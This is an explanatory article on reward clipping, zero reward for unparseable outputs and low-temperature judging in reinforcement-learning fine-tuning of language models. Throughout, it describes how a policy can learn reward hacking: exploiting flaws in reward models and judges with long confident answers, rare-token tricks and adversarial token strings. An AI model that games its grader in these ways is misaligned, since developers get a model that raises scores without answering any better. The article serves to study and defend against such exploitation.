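# Reward clipping, zero reward for unparseable outputs and low-temperature judging as safeguards against reward exploitation

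## How a reward is computed in training, and where the three safeguards sit

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training. A program samples responses from the model, gives each a numerical score, and changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the score the "reward" and the model being trained the "policy". The reward usually only approximates what the developers care about. People cannot grade millions of responses, so a second model often does the grading, and the policy can learn to raise that model's score without answering any better. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking.

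Training programs often apply three safeguards to the score, each of which takes a line or two of code. They clip the score to a fixed range, give zero to outputs they cannot parse, and sample the grading model at low temperature, which makes its verdicts nearly repeatable. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes one training run at Los Alamos National Laboratory that used all three. Where a safeguard acts in the training step determines what it can catch.

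### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a question about physics. The policy writes several responses, which differ because the program draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the policy's probabilities. A reward procedure scores each response. In the simplest arrangement that Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the procedure assigns one reward for the whole response at its last token and zero at every earlier token.

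A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the program subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy normally gets on that prompt. The result is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and zero leaves their probabilities unchanged.

The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains a value function next to the policy, a network that predicts the reward still to come. For language models this is awkward. The value function is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make a prediction at every token although only the last one carries a score. *DeepSeekMath*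 (2024) proposed GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which drops the value function and uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the group-relative advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four responses earn rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 0.2 to all four rewards would not change the advantages, because they depend only on how each reward compares with the others in its group. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. This is one reason groups tend to be large. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, sampled 64 responses per question.

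The update usually also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, normally the model it started from. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added this penalty to the reward at each token to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. GRPO puts it in the loss instead, so it does not enter the advantage. Its use has since declined, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers turn it off. Without the penalty, preventing over-optimisation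 depends more on the reward itself.

### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses for which somebody has recorded which one is better. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$P(y_1 > y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The reward model is fitted only to differences between scores, so a model that added 100 to every score would fit the same data equally well. Its scale therefore has no natural zero, minimum or maximum, and someone has to choose these before "clip the reward" or "give zero" has a definite meaning.

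A judge is a language model that reads a prompt containing the question, the policy's response and usually some grading instructions, then writes a verdict that a program turns into a number. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The range of scores is known beforehand, since a rubric whose weights add up to ten allows at most ten points. However, the program has to read the reward from the judge's text, which can be malformed.

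Both kinds of grader have flaws that a policy can exploit. A reward model is trained on a finite set of responses. As the policy trains, its outputs become less like those responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues connect this to the way scores can jump after a minor rewording. Lambert gives two examples of what policies learn as a result: long, confident answers that score well but help no one, and repetitions of rare tokens that raise the score because of an artefact of the reward model's training.

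Judges have biases, including a preference for text they generated themselves and, in comparisons, for a response in a particular position. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. If this also holds for judges, it is a concern for training, because random errors partly cancel over many samples, while a steady bias rewards the policy every time it uses the same trick.

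### Over-optimisation

By 2022 researchers had often seen a policy get worse after too much training against a reward model, but few had measured the effect, because each measurement would have needed new human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

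The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Over-optimisation is the stretch where the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, possibly on new prompts too, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. Scoring more test prompts with the same grader would therefore not necessarily reveal the problem.

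Gao and colleagues also found formulas for the gold curve. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and under best-of-n sampling, where one draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it follows $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$, with separately fitted constants. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets training run longer before quality falls. In the reinforcement-learning runs $\alpha$ could stay the same for proxies of every size, and $\beta$ carried the difference. For best-of-n the formula also passed a genuine test: the authors wrote it down after seeing data up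 to n = 1,000 and it held up to n = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the KL penalty worked like stopping the run early, which weakens the case for relying on it in place of other safeguards. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model the score was the same with or without the penalty. The paper notes that this finding could be sensitive to its training settings. The gold score also came from a 6-billion-parameter model, applied without noise, and people are less consistent and harder to imitate.

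The curve has held up well elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked at methods that train no separate reward model, used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how far better data would help. The achievable gain grows roughly as

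$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Past the point where $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings nothing and risks a decline. Ten times as many comparisons raise that point by only about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten). More preference data does help, then, but slowly and at considerable expense, which goes some way to explaining the appeal of safeguards that cost almost nothing.

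### The three safeguards

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range by the nearest end of the range. With lower end $a$ and upper end $b$,

$$r' = \min(\max(r, a), b)$$

When rewards are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, a reward of 1.3 becomes 1, −0.2 becomes 0, and 0.6 stays the same. Clipping happens after the grader produces a number and before the program computes advantages.

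The program computes $r$ normally if it can parse the output. Otherwise there is no number to clip, so it sets $r$ to a default reward $r_0$, usually 0. Programmers call this a fail-closed default because a failure earns no credit. A fail-open default would give credit, and masking would leave the response out of the update. Zero is the lowest possible reward only if the range starts at zero. Gao and colleagues, for instance, shifted their reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. On that scale, a default of zero would match the starting policy's average score.

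The term "parse failure" covers two different events. In the first, the policy's output is at fault, either because it has no final answer in the agreed format or because it was cut off at the length limit. Lambert recommends running the reward model only on completed responses and penalising the rest, since scores for truncated text are unpredictable. This penalty can teach the policy to finish its answers. In the second, the policy's response is readable but the judge's reply is malformed. A zero then penalises the policy for the judge's error, and a good response may score as a bad one (a false negative). The two cases can overlap, since an odd or very long response could itself cause the judge to break format.

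Low-temperature judging acts earliest, while the judge is still writing. Before each token a language model computes a number, a logit, for every token it might write next. The temperature $T$ divides the logits before the program turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to write a score, with a logit of 2 for "5", a logit of 1 for "4", and negligible probability on every other token. At temperature $T = 1$, it writes "5" about 73% of the time and "4" about 27%. At $T = 0.1$, the value Bhattarai and colleagues used, it writes "4" about once in 22,000 samples. The low temperature applies only to the judge, because the policy still needs enough randomness to produce responses worth comparing.

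### Reward clipping and ratio clipping

PPO and GRPO already contain a clip, and it has nothing to do with the range of the reward. For each token the program computes the probability that the current policy gives it, divided by the probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the response. Call this ratio $\rho$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

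with $\epsilon$ commonly 0.2. When the advantage $A$ is positive and the token has already become more than 20% likelier, the expression goes flat and the token gets no further push from this batch. The same happens in reverse for negative advantages. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds a useful caution: the clip removes the incentive to go further, and it does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence themselves.

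There is good evidence that ratio clipping steadies training. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a KL penalty. But those experiments took the reward as correct. If a response fools the judge and gets a positive advantage, ratio clipping only limits how far one batch can move the policy towards that response. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the ratio starts again at 1 and the response can be reinforced further. Reward clipping acts earlier, by changing the reward from which the program computes the advantage.

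The separation is only partial. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, and that this seemed to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, though they did not know why.

### One judge reply on its way to a reward

In this invented example, which follows the template that Bhattarai and colleagues published, the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" The rubric gives 5 points for saying that ice is less dense than liquid water (c1), 3 for explaining the open lattice in which hydrogen bonds hold the molecules (c2), and 2 for giving the two densities (c3), so the total weight is 10. The judge replies in JSON, a text format for structured data, as instructed:

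```json
{
  "scores": {"c1": 5, "c2": 6, "c3": 0},
  "total": 11,
  "max_total": 10,
  "reasoning": "Density and lattice well explained. No figures given."
}
```

The program first tries to parse the reply as JSON, and in this case it succeeds. A missing brace would have made parsing fail, as would a sentence before the opening brace if the parser were strict. The reward would then have been zero, however good the response was.

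The program then checks the reply against the schema, which describes what a valid reply must contain. All the fields are present and every criterion has a numeric score, so the reply passes a simple schema. The program adds up the criterion scores itself and gets 5 + 6 + 0 = 11. It normalises this sum by dividing it by the rubric's total weight of 10, which gives 1.1. It then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so the reward is 1.

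The response gets a perfect mark even though it left out the densities. The judge gave six points on a criterion worth three, and clipping the total does not detect this. If the program had first limited each criterion score to its weight, the sum would have been 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 and the reward 0.8. If the schema had stated a maximum of 3 for c2, the judge's reply would have failed the check and the reward would have been 0. The same reply can therefore lead to a reward of 1, 0.8 or 0 in three programs that all clip the reward and give zero to invalid output. Bhattarai and colleagues define each criterion score as lying between zero and the criterion's weight, and say they clip "to handle schema or numerical edge cases".

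The paper calls its zero reward for invalid replies "conservative". The term also fits the upper clipping limit, because both reduce the reward when there is reason to doubt the score. It fits low-temperature judging only loosely, because a judge whose most likely score is too high will give that score almost every time.

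## What published recipes and training software do

Reward clipping was in use before it was applied to language models. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games, using the same settings for every game. Some games award single points and others award hundreds, so they clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1. This kept the updates to a comparable size and allowed them to use one learning rate for all the games. The known drawback was that an agent could no longer distinguish a large gain from a small one. The clipping was not a safeguard against flawed graders, since the score came from the game itself.

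The Atari precedent still appears in ooples' *RewardClippingConfig*, a page of beginner documentation for a small machine-learning library. The page gives stability as the reason to clip rewards when their sizes vary widely.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is closer to the present concern because Anthropic distrusted the grader. A language model compared pairs of responses for harmlessness, and when it reasoned step by step first, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic clamped them to between 40% and 60% before training a reward model on them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of about 0.4, so the clamp reduced the score differences that the reward model learned. The clamp applied to the labels and did not limit the reward during reinforcement learning.

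### Defaults in training libraries

OpenRLHF, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, by default clips raw rewards to the range from −10 to 10 before it computes advantages, according to its *RL Training Guide*.

The default range is very wide. It allows two responses to differ by 20 points, while under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 10 already gives the higher-scoring response a 99.995% chance of being the better one. Clipping to this range would stop an outlying score of 1,000 from dominating an update, but it would not stop a policy from learning to write long, confident answers that score 6 where plain ones score 3. The limits have no effect on a maths checker that returns 0 or 1.

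The default could also do harm, since a reward model's scale has no natural zero. If a model scored most responses above 10, clipping would set those scores to 10 and remove the differences between them that the policy is supposed to learn from. OpenRLHF has a separate option that normalises rewards by their running mean and standard deviation.

TRL is a similar library from the company Hugging Face. For an older version of its PPO trainer, the *TRL documentation* lists score clipping alongside score scaling and normalisation, all three "to improve training stability", and credits the suggestion to the paper *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. TRL's GRPO trainer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so halving every reward changes nothing. Users can switch off this division, which may bias training according to how hard a question is. The documentation warns that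 the size of the updates then depends directly on the raw reward scale. With the division off, moving from a 0–10 scale to a 0–1 scale also makes the updates ten times smaller, separately from any effect on extreme scores.

TorchRL, a general reinforcement-learning library, includes a ready-made function for clipping rewards, described in PyTorch's *RewardClipping*. The function has no default limits, so the user has to choose them. Bhattarai and colleagues used another library, NeMo-RL, for their Los Alamos run and clipped rewards to between 0 and 1, the range of a normalised rubric score.

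In a configuration file, "clip" can refer to settings other than reward clipping. An older version of the *Config Explanation* for verl, another widely used library, shows a gradient clip of 1.0 and a clip ratio of 0.2. The gradient clip limits how far one update can move the weights, and the clip ratio sets PPO's ratio clipping. Neither changes the reward. A single OpenRLHF guide lists settings for clipping the ratio, the value function and the reward.

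### Four recipes from 2025 and 2026

Research papers often explain their reward rules more fully than library manuals do. In *DCPO*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and used a program to check the final answers. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 reasoning model to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer to a reference. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used rubrics for medical and academic questions, and the judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

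| Recipe | Grader | Possible rewards | Unusable output | Judge temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Answer-checking program | −1, 0 or 1 | −1 for a badly formatted response | No judge |
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4o with a reference answer | −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 off for a badly formatted response | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Copy of the starting policy, one verdict per criterion | At most 1, sometimes below 0 | 0 for a criterion unless the verdict is "True" | Not stated |
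| Bhattarai and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B with a rubric | 0 to 1, clipped | 0 if the judge's reply does not parse | 0.1 |

Only Bhattarai and colleagues mention clipping the reward, and the other three recipes hardly need it. A rule that can return only −1, 0 or 1 cannot produce extreme values that would need clipping. Clipping probably matters less when verdicts and checklists replace the unbounded scores of a trained reward model.

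Four recipes are too few to estimate how often these settings are used, and a setting may have been used even if the paper doesn't mention it. Documents of this kind are good evidence of what developers usually do and, when they explain their choices, why. They are poor evidence of whether a setting limits over-optimisation, because testing that takes at least two runs that differ only in that setting.

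### The price of a badly formatted answer

The recipes differ most in how they treat a response in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for any answer in the wrong format. They prompt the model to put its final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`.

Suppose a group contains one correct response, two wrong ones and one badly formatted one. With ordinary GRPO, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the badly formatted response earned 0 instead, the advantages would be +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. Penalizing bad formatting with −1 therefore has the side effect that the wrong answers no longer count as worse than average.

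The effect is stronger when nobody in the group gets the answer right. Three wrong answers and one badly formatted one have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1, and each wrong answer receives an advantage of +0.58. The policy learns to repeat wrong answers because they were tidy. With a reward of 0 for bad format, all four rewards would be equal and the group would teach nothing. (Yang and colleagues' own algorithm also takes account of rewards from earlier steps, so its exact numbers differ.)

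This may be a reasonable trade-off early in training, when a model that never boxes its answer cannot get any reward. Yang and colleagues found that in the first few steps more than 90% of responses had a non-zero advantage, largely because many broke the format and received negative rewards. The share then dropped, and they infer that models quickly learn a fixed answer pattern.

Mao and colleagues rank the cases differently. Their model is supposed to produce one block of reasoning and then one summary, but occasionally it closes the reasoning several times and gives the right answer each time. They did not want to treat such a response as fully correct, since the format is wrong, or as incorrect, since the answer is right. So they subtract 0.5 for the wrong format, which gives a badly formatted response 0.5 if its answer is right and −0.5 if its answer is wrong.

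Mao and colleagues' rule scores a right answer in the wrong format above a wrong answer in the right format, and Yang and colleagues' rule does the opposite. The choice partly depends on the grader, because a badly formatted response can get partial credit for its answer only if the grader can find that answer. GPT-4o can read an answer in a messy response, but a program that looks for a boxed answer may have nothing to compare.

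### What else ends up as zero

Many reward procedures give zero for several different outcomes. Mao and colleagues' judge replies with one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect, or C for not attempted. An A earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. This is a simple and robust way to parse a judge's output, but it encourages guessing, because a policy that admits it does not know the answer gets the same reward as one that invents a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.1.

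A parser can easily give correct answers zero reward too. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the TRL guide to a close relative of GRPO, includes a short example of an accuracy reward that extracts the text inside `\boxed{}` and checks whether it exactly matches the reference answer. If there is no box, the code compares an empty string, so the response earns 0, as a wrong answer would. But the code stops extracting at the first closing brace. If a model correctly writes `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` for one half, the code extracts only `\frac{1`, which doesn't match the reference, and the response earns 0. This is teaching code, and TRL also supplies a ready-made accuracy reward.

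In the same guide, a reward function can return `None` instead of a number when it does not apply to a prompt, for example when a maths checker meets a coding task. This avoids scoring a response on something it never attempted. Returning `None` can also hide mistakes. In the printed example, the dataset labels its programming tasks "code" but the function meant to score them checks for "coding", so neither of the two reward functions would score them.

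Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues note that one of their training sets contains answers converted into the wrong integers. Every response to such a problem most likely scores 0, and because equal rewards produce no advantage, the policy learns nothing from it. They regard this as a useful filter. The zeros are harmless because the whole group receives them, whereas a zero given to one good response in a group pushes the policy away from that response.

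In rubric scoring, a default of 0 withholds credit on positive criteria but waives the penalty on negative ones. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a response earns a criterion's weight if the judge's verdict is "True", and 0 otherwise. Their formula divides the total by the sum of the positive weights only, which allows for criteria with negative weights, such as a penalty for dangerous advice. If the weights are 5, 3 and −4, a response that triggers only the penalty scores −4/8, or −0.5. If the judge fails to return "True" for that criterion, for any reason, the response scores 0 instead.

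### Responses cut off at the length limit

Training software often has a separate rule for truncated responses. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that does not finish with an end-of-text token, because this can help the model write more coherent text. TRL also has a setting that masks truncated responses to exclude them from the update.

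OpenRLHF lets the user either replace the reward of a truncated response with a negative number, such as −0.5, or multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplication works as a penalty only if the reward is positive. If a reward model gave a poor response −4, a factor of 0.5 would raise that to −2, so the policy would gain from having the response truncated. With rewards of 0 and 1, multiplication never raises the reward, but a truncated wrong answer gets no penalty because its reward is already 0. OpenRLHF also has a softer rule that starts to penalise responses as they approach the length limit.

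### The judge's temperature

Three of the recipes use a judge, but only Bhattarai and colleagues report its temperature. They chose 0.1 "to reduce reward variance" and do not explain why they preferred it to 0 or 0.3. Each training step needed 2,048 verdicts, one for each of 32 responses to each of 64 prompts. Because each response received only one verdict, any randomness in the judge directly affected that response's reward.

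Mao and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-4o and the full judging prompt but not the temperature, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess whether Mao's team lowered it or used the provider's default. They warn that a weaker judge may mark long, incorrect answers as correct, which suggests they worried more about the judge's ability than its randomness.

Zhang and colleagues report several temperatures but don't explicitly give the judge's. They generate the policy's training responses at 0.7 and its test responses at 0. A third temperature controls how their method divides a response's reward among its tokens. Readers could easily mistake the 0 for the judge's temperature during training.

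The missing temperature matters because the verdict in their formula is a random draw from the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives "True" a probability of 60% at temperature 1, the response earns the criterion's points 60% of the time. At temperature 0.1 it would earn them about 98% of the time, and at 0 it would always earn them.

### Which settings the papers tested

Researchers usually test the parts of their method that they present as new. Yang and colleagues ran separate experiments on their methods of clipping ratios, standardising advantages and averaging the loss, but kept the rewards at 1, 0 and −1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues compared several formulas for dividing a reward among tokens. Bhattarai and colleagues describe reward clipping, zero reward for parse failures and low-temperature judging as "safeguards that make the structured reward usable inside an online RL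 loop", not as separate contributions.

Mao and colleagues come closest to testing one of these choices. They report that changing the size of the format penalty barely affected their results, though they give no figures for other values. They attribute this to the tiny fraction of responses that broke the format. The finding is therefore little evidence about a model that breaks the format often, as Yang and colleagues' models did at the start of training.

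## What theory says about caps, defaults and judge noise

Papers seldom test these settings separately, but arithmetic can show much of what they should do. The calculations assume an idealised learner that either reaches the best policy its objective allows or makes updates that always equal their average. A real run stops early and may never sample a rare exploit. Theory can therefore show the direction of a safeguard's effect and where it must fail, but not how often policies find exploits or how much damage the safeguard prevents.

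### The best policy under a KL penalty

A common objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For one prompt, with $p_0$ for the starting policy, training maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(y)$ to zero gives

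$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives the optimum, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in a few lines:

$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In physics, this formula is called the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) adds the condition that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting policy must be finite. An upper limit on the reward guarantees this.

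### What a cap does to a single exploit

If the starting policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model gives the exploit 6 and everything else 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{(6-1)/\beta}$. Capping the reward at 2 shrinks the gap from 5 to 1, which reduces the multiplier to $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Cap | β | Odds multiplied by | Exploit's share at the optimum |
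|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |

The cap works very well when β is 0.5, but the exploit takes over again when β falls to 0.1. Only the gap divided by β matters, so a gap of 1 at a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 5 at a β of 0.5. An exploit this rare reaches half of all responses when the gap is about 9.2 times β. The cap therefore works only together with the penalty, and a developer who weakens the penalty has to lower the cap to match. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however small their lead.

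In the Los Alamos run, Bhattarai and colleagues used a β of 0.01 and clipped rewards to between 0 and 1. Under the formula, raising the reward by just 0.1 would multiply an exploit's odds by 22,026. This is not a forecast, because the run may not have come close to the optimum that the formula describes. But the formula gives little reason to think that the ceiling of 1 was limiting exploits.

A cap also has no effect on an exploit that scores below it. Suppose the starting policy writes long, confident answers 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1.8 and plain answers 1. With β at 0.5, their share rises to about 36%, with or without a cap at 2. This kind of exploit may well be the more common one, since a policy is much more likely to sample a behavior it already produces often than a one-in-10,000 trick.

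Clipping gives the same reward to every output that scores above the cap. With a cap of 2, an excellent answer that deserves 3 and an exploit that scores 6 both get 2, and the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the initial policy did. This helps if the exploit was rare at the start, but clipping also removes the incentive to favor excellent answers over good ones that reach the cap.

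Real training may not preserve those frequencies. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO without a KL penalty as competition between types of response. Among equally correct types, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaced the others. By the same logic, if an honest answer and an exploit both score at the cap, the one that was more common at first should displace the other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related qualitative prediction for training with a KL penalty. If the model cannot represent the optimum exactly, a small β pushes it towards a few high-reward outputs, even if the result is very different from the starting policy.

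### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Under GRPO, a cap can have less effect than the optimum suggests. In a group of eight responses where seven earn 1 and the exploit earns 6, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Capping the exploit's reward at 2 leaves these advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. Without that division, the cap would reduce the exploit's advantage from 4.38 to 0.88.

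The cap does help under GRPO when the honest responses differ from each other. Suppose two of them earn 0.5, three earn 1 and two earn 1.5:

| Exploit's reward | Exploit's advantage | Honest 0.5 | Honest 1 | Honest 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.65 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| 6 | +2.59 | −0.67 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| 2 (capped) | +1.81 | −1.29 | −0.26 | +0.77 |

Without a cap, the update pushes all seven honest responses down, and when the exploit's reward is 100, it barely distinguishes the best of them from the worst. The cap restores that distinction and lets the update push the best honest responses up. It does far less to reduce the push toward the exploit, which is still the largest in the group.

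*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that as one reward in a group of $G$ goes to infinity, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, and the differences among those others vanish. GRPO therefore already limits the advantage one extreme reward can receive, and the main harm from an outlier is the loss of information about how the other outputs compare. The paper's remedy is a smooth form of clipping that compresses each reward's distance from a robust estimate of the group's centre.

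A bounded reward can still dominate training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that receive a small extra reward at every step. The sum of these extra rewards over an episode was bounded, but the GRPO implementation normalised the rewards of individual steps instead of using that sum, so the extra reward could outweigh the task reward. The paper calls this "bounded returns, unbounded advantages".

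How much a cap matters therefore depends on the algorithm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the three methods' advantage calculations differ only in how they treat the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so a cap keeps its full effect on the size of the update.

### Errors with no upper limit

The examples so far gave the exploit a fixed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens if the reward model's errors can be arbitrarily large. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. What matters is how fast large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential:

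$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If large errors cause the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, the average true quality of such policies approaches a value no better than the starting policy's. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

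The proof shifts a small amount of probability to the extreme tail. If rewards exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1, the average reward is 1.5 and one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time has an average reward of about 16.5, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15. A policy that scores above 100,000 on 0.01% of responses has the same average at a KL divergence of 0.0024, and the other 99.99% of its responses come from practically the same distribution as before. A developer who watched only the KL divergence and the average reward would conclude that the run had gone very well.

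With light-tailed rewards this cannot happen, because a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Clipping every reward makes the distribution light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues say outright that a bounded reward can prevent the catastrophe. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, shows by how much. If rewards lie between $a$ and $b$, a policy at KL divergence $D$ can change the average reward by at most

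$$(b - a)\sqrt{D/2}$$

At a divergence of 0.0024, the bound is about 3.5% of the range. It limits reward inflation only while the policy stays close to its starting point. With a small β, the policy can move far away, and the 69% from the earlier example becomes possible again.

The limit also has to apply to each response's reward, not just to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that maps the average reward into a bounded range and then subtracts the KL penalty. All its near-optimal policies have almost no quality gain, because a tiny number of enormous rewards is enough to bring the bounded average close to its maximum, and the policy then gains most by reducing its KL divergence.

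Clipping has a drawback when large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping those profits would leave the agent with no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two actual reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token strings with a method built for attacking chatbots. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026, but the string was so improbable that the KL divergence would have been 13.35. They searched only a tiny part of the possible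 strings, and both reward models are small by current standards.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, and that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. They show how easily this can happen with an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is present only when quality is middling. Selecting for very high proxy reward then picks out middling responses with large errors, and the expected quality goes to zero. If they are right, much of the over-optimisation seen in practice comes from errors of moderate size, and a cap high enough to spare good responses would not remove those errors.

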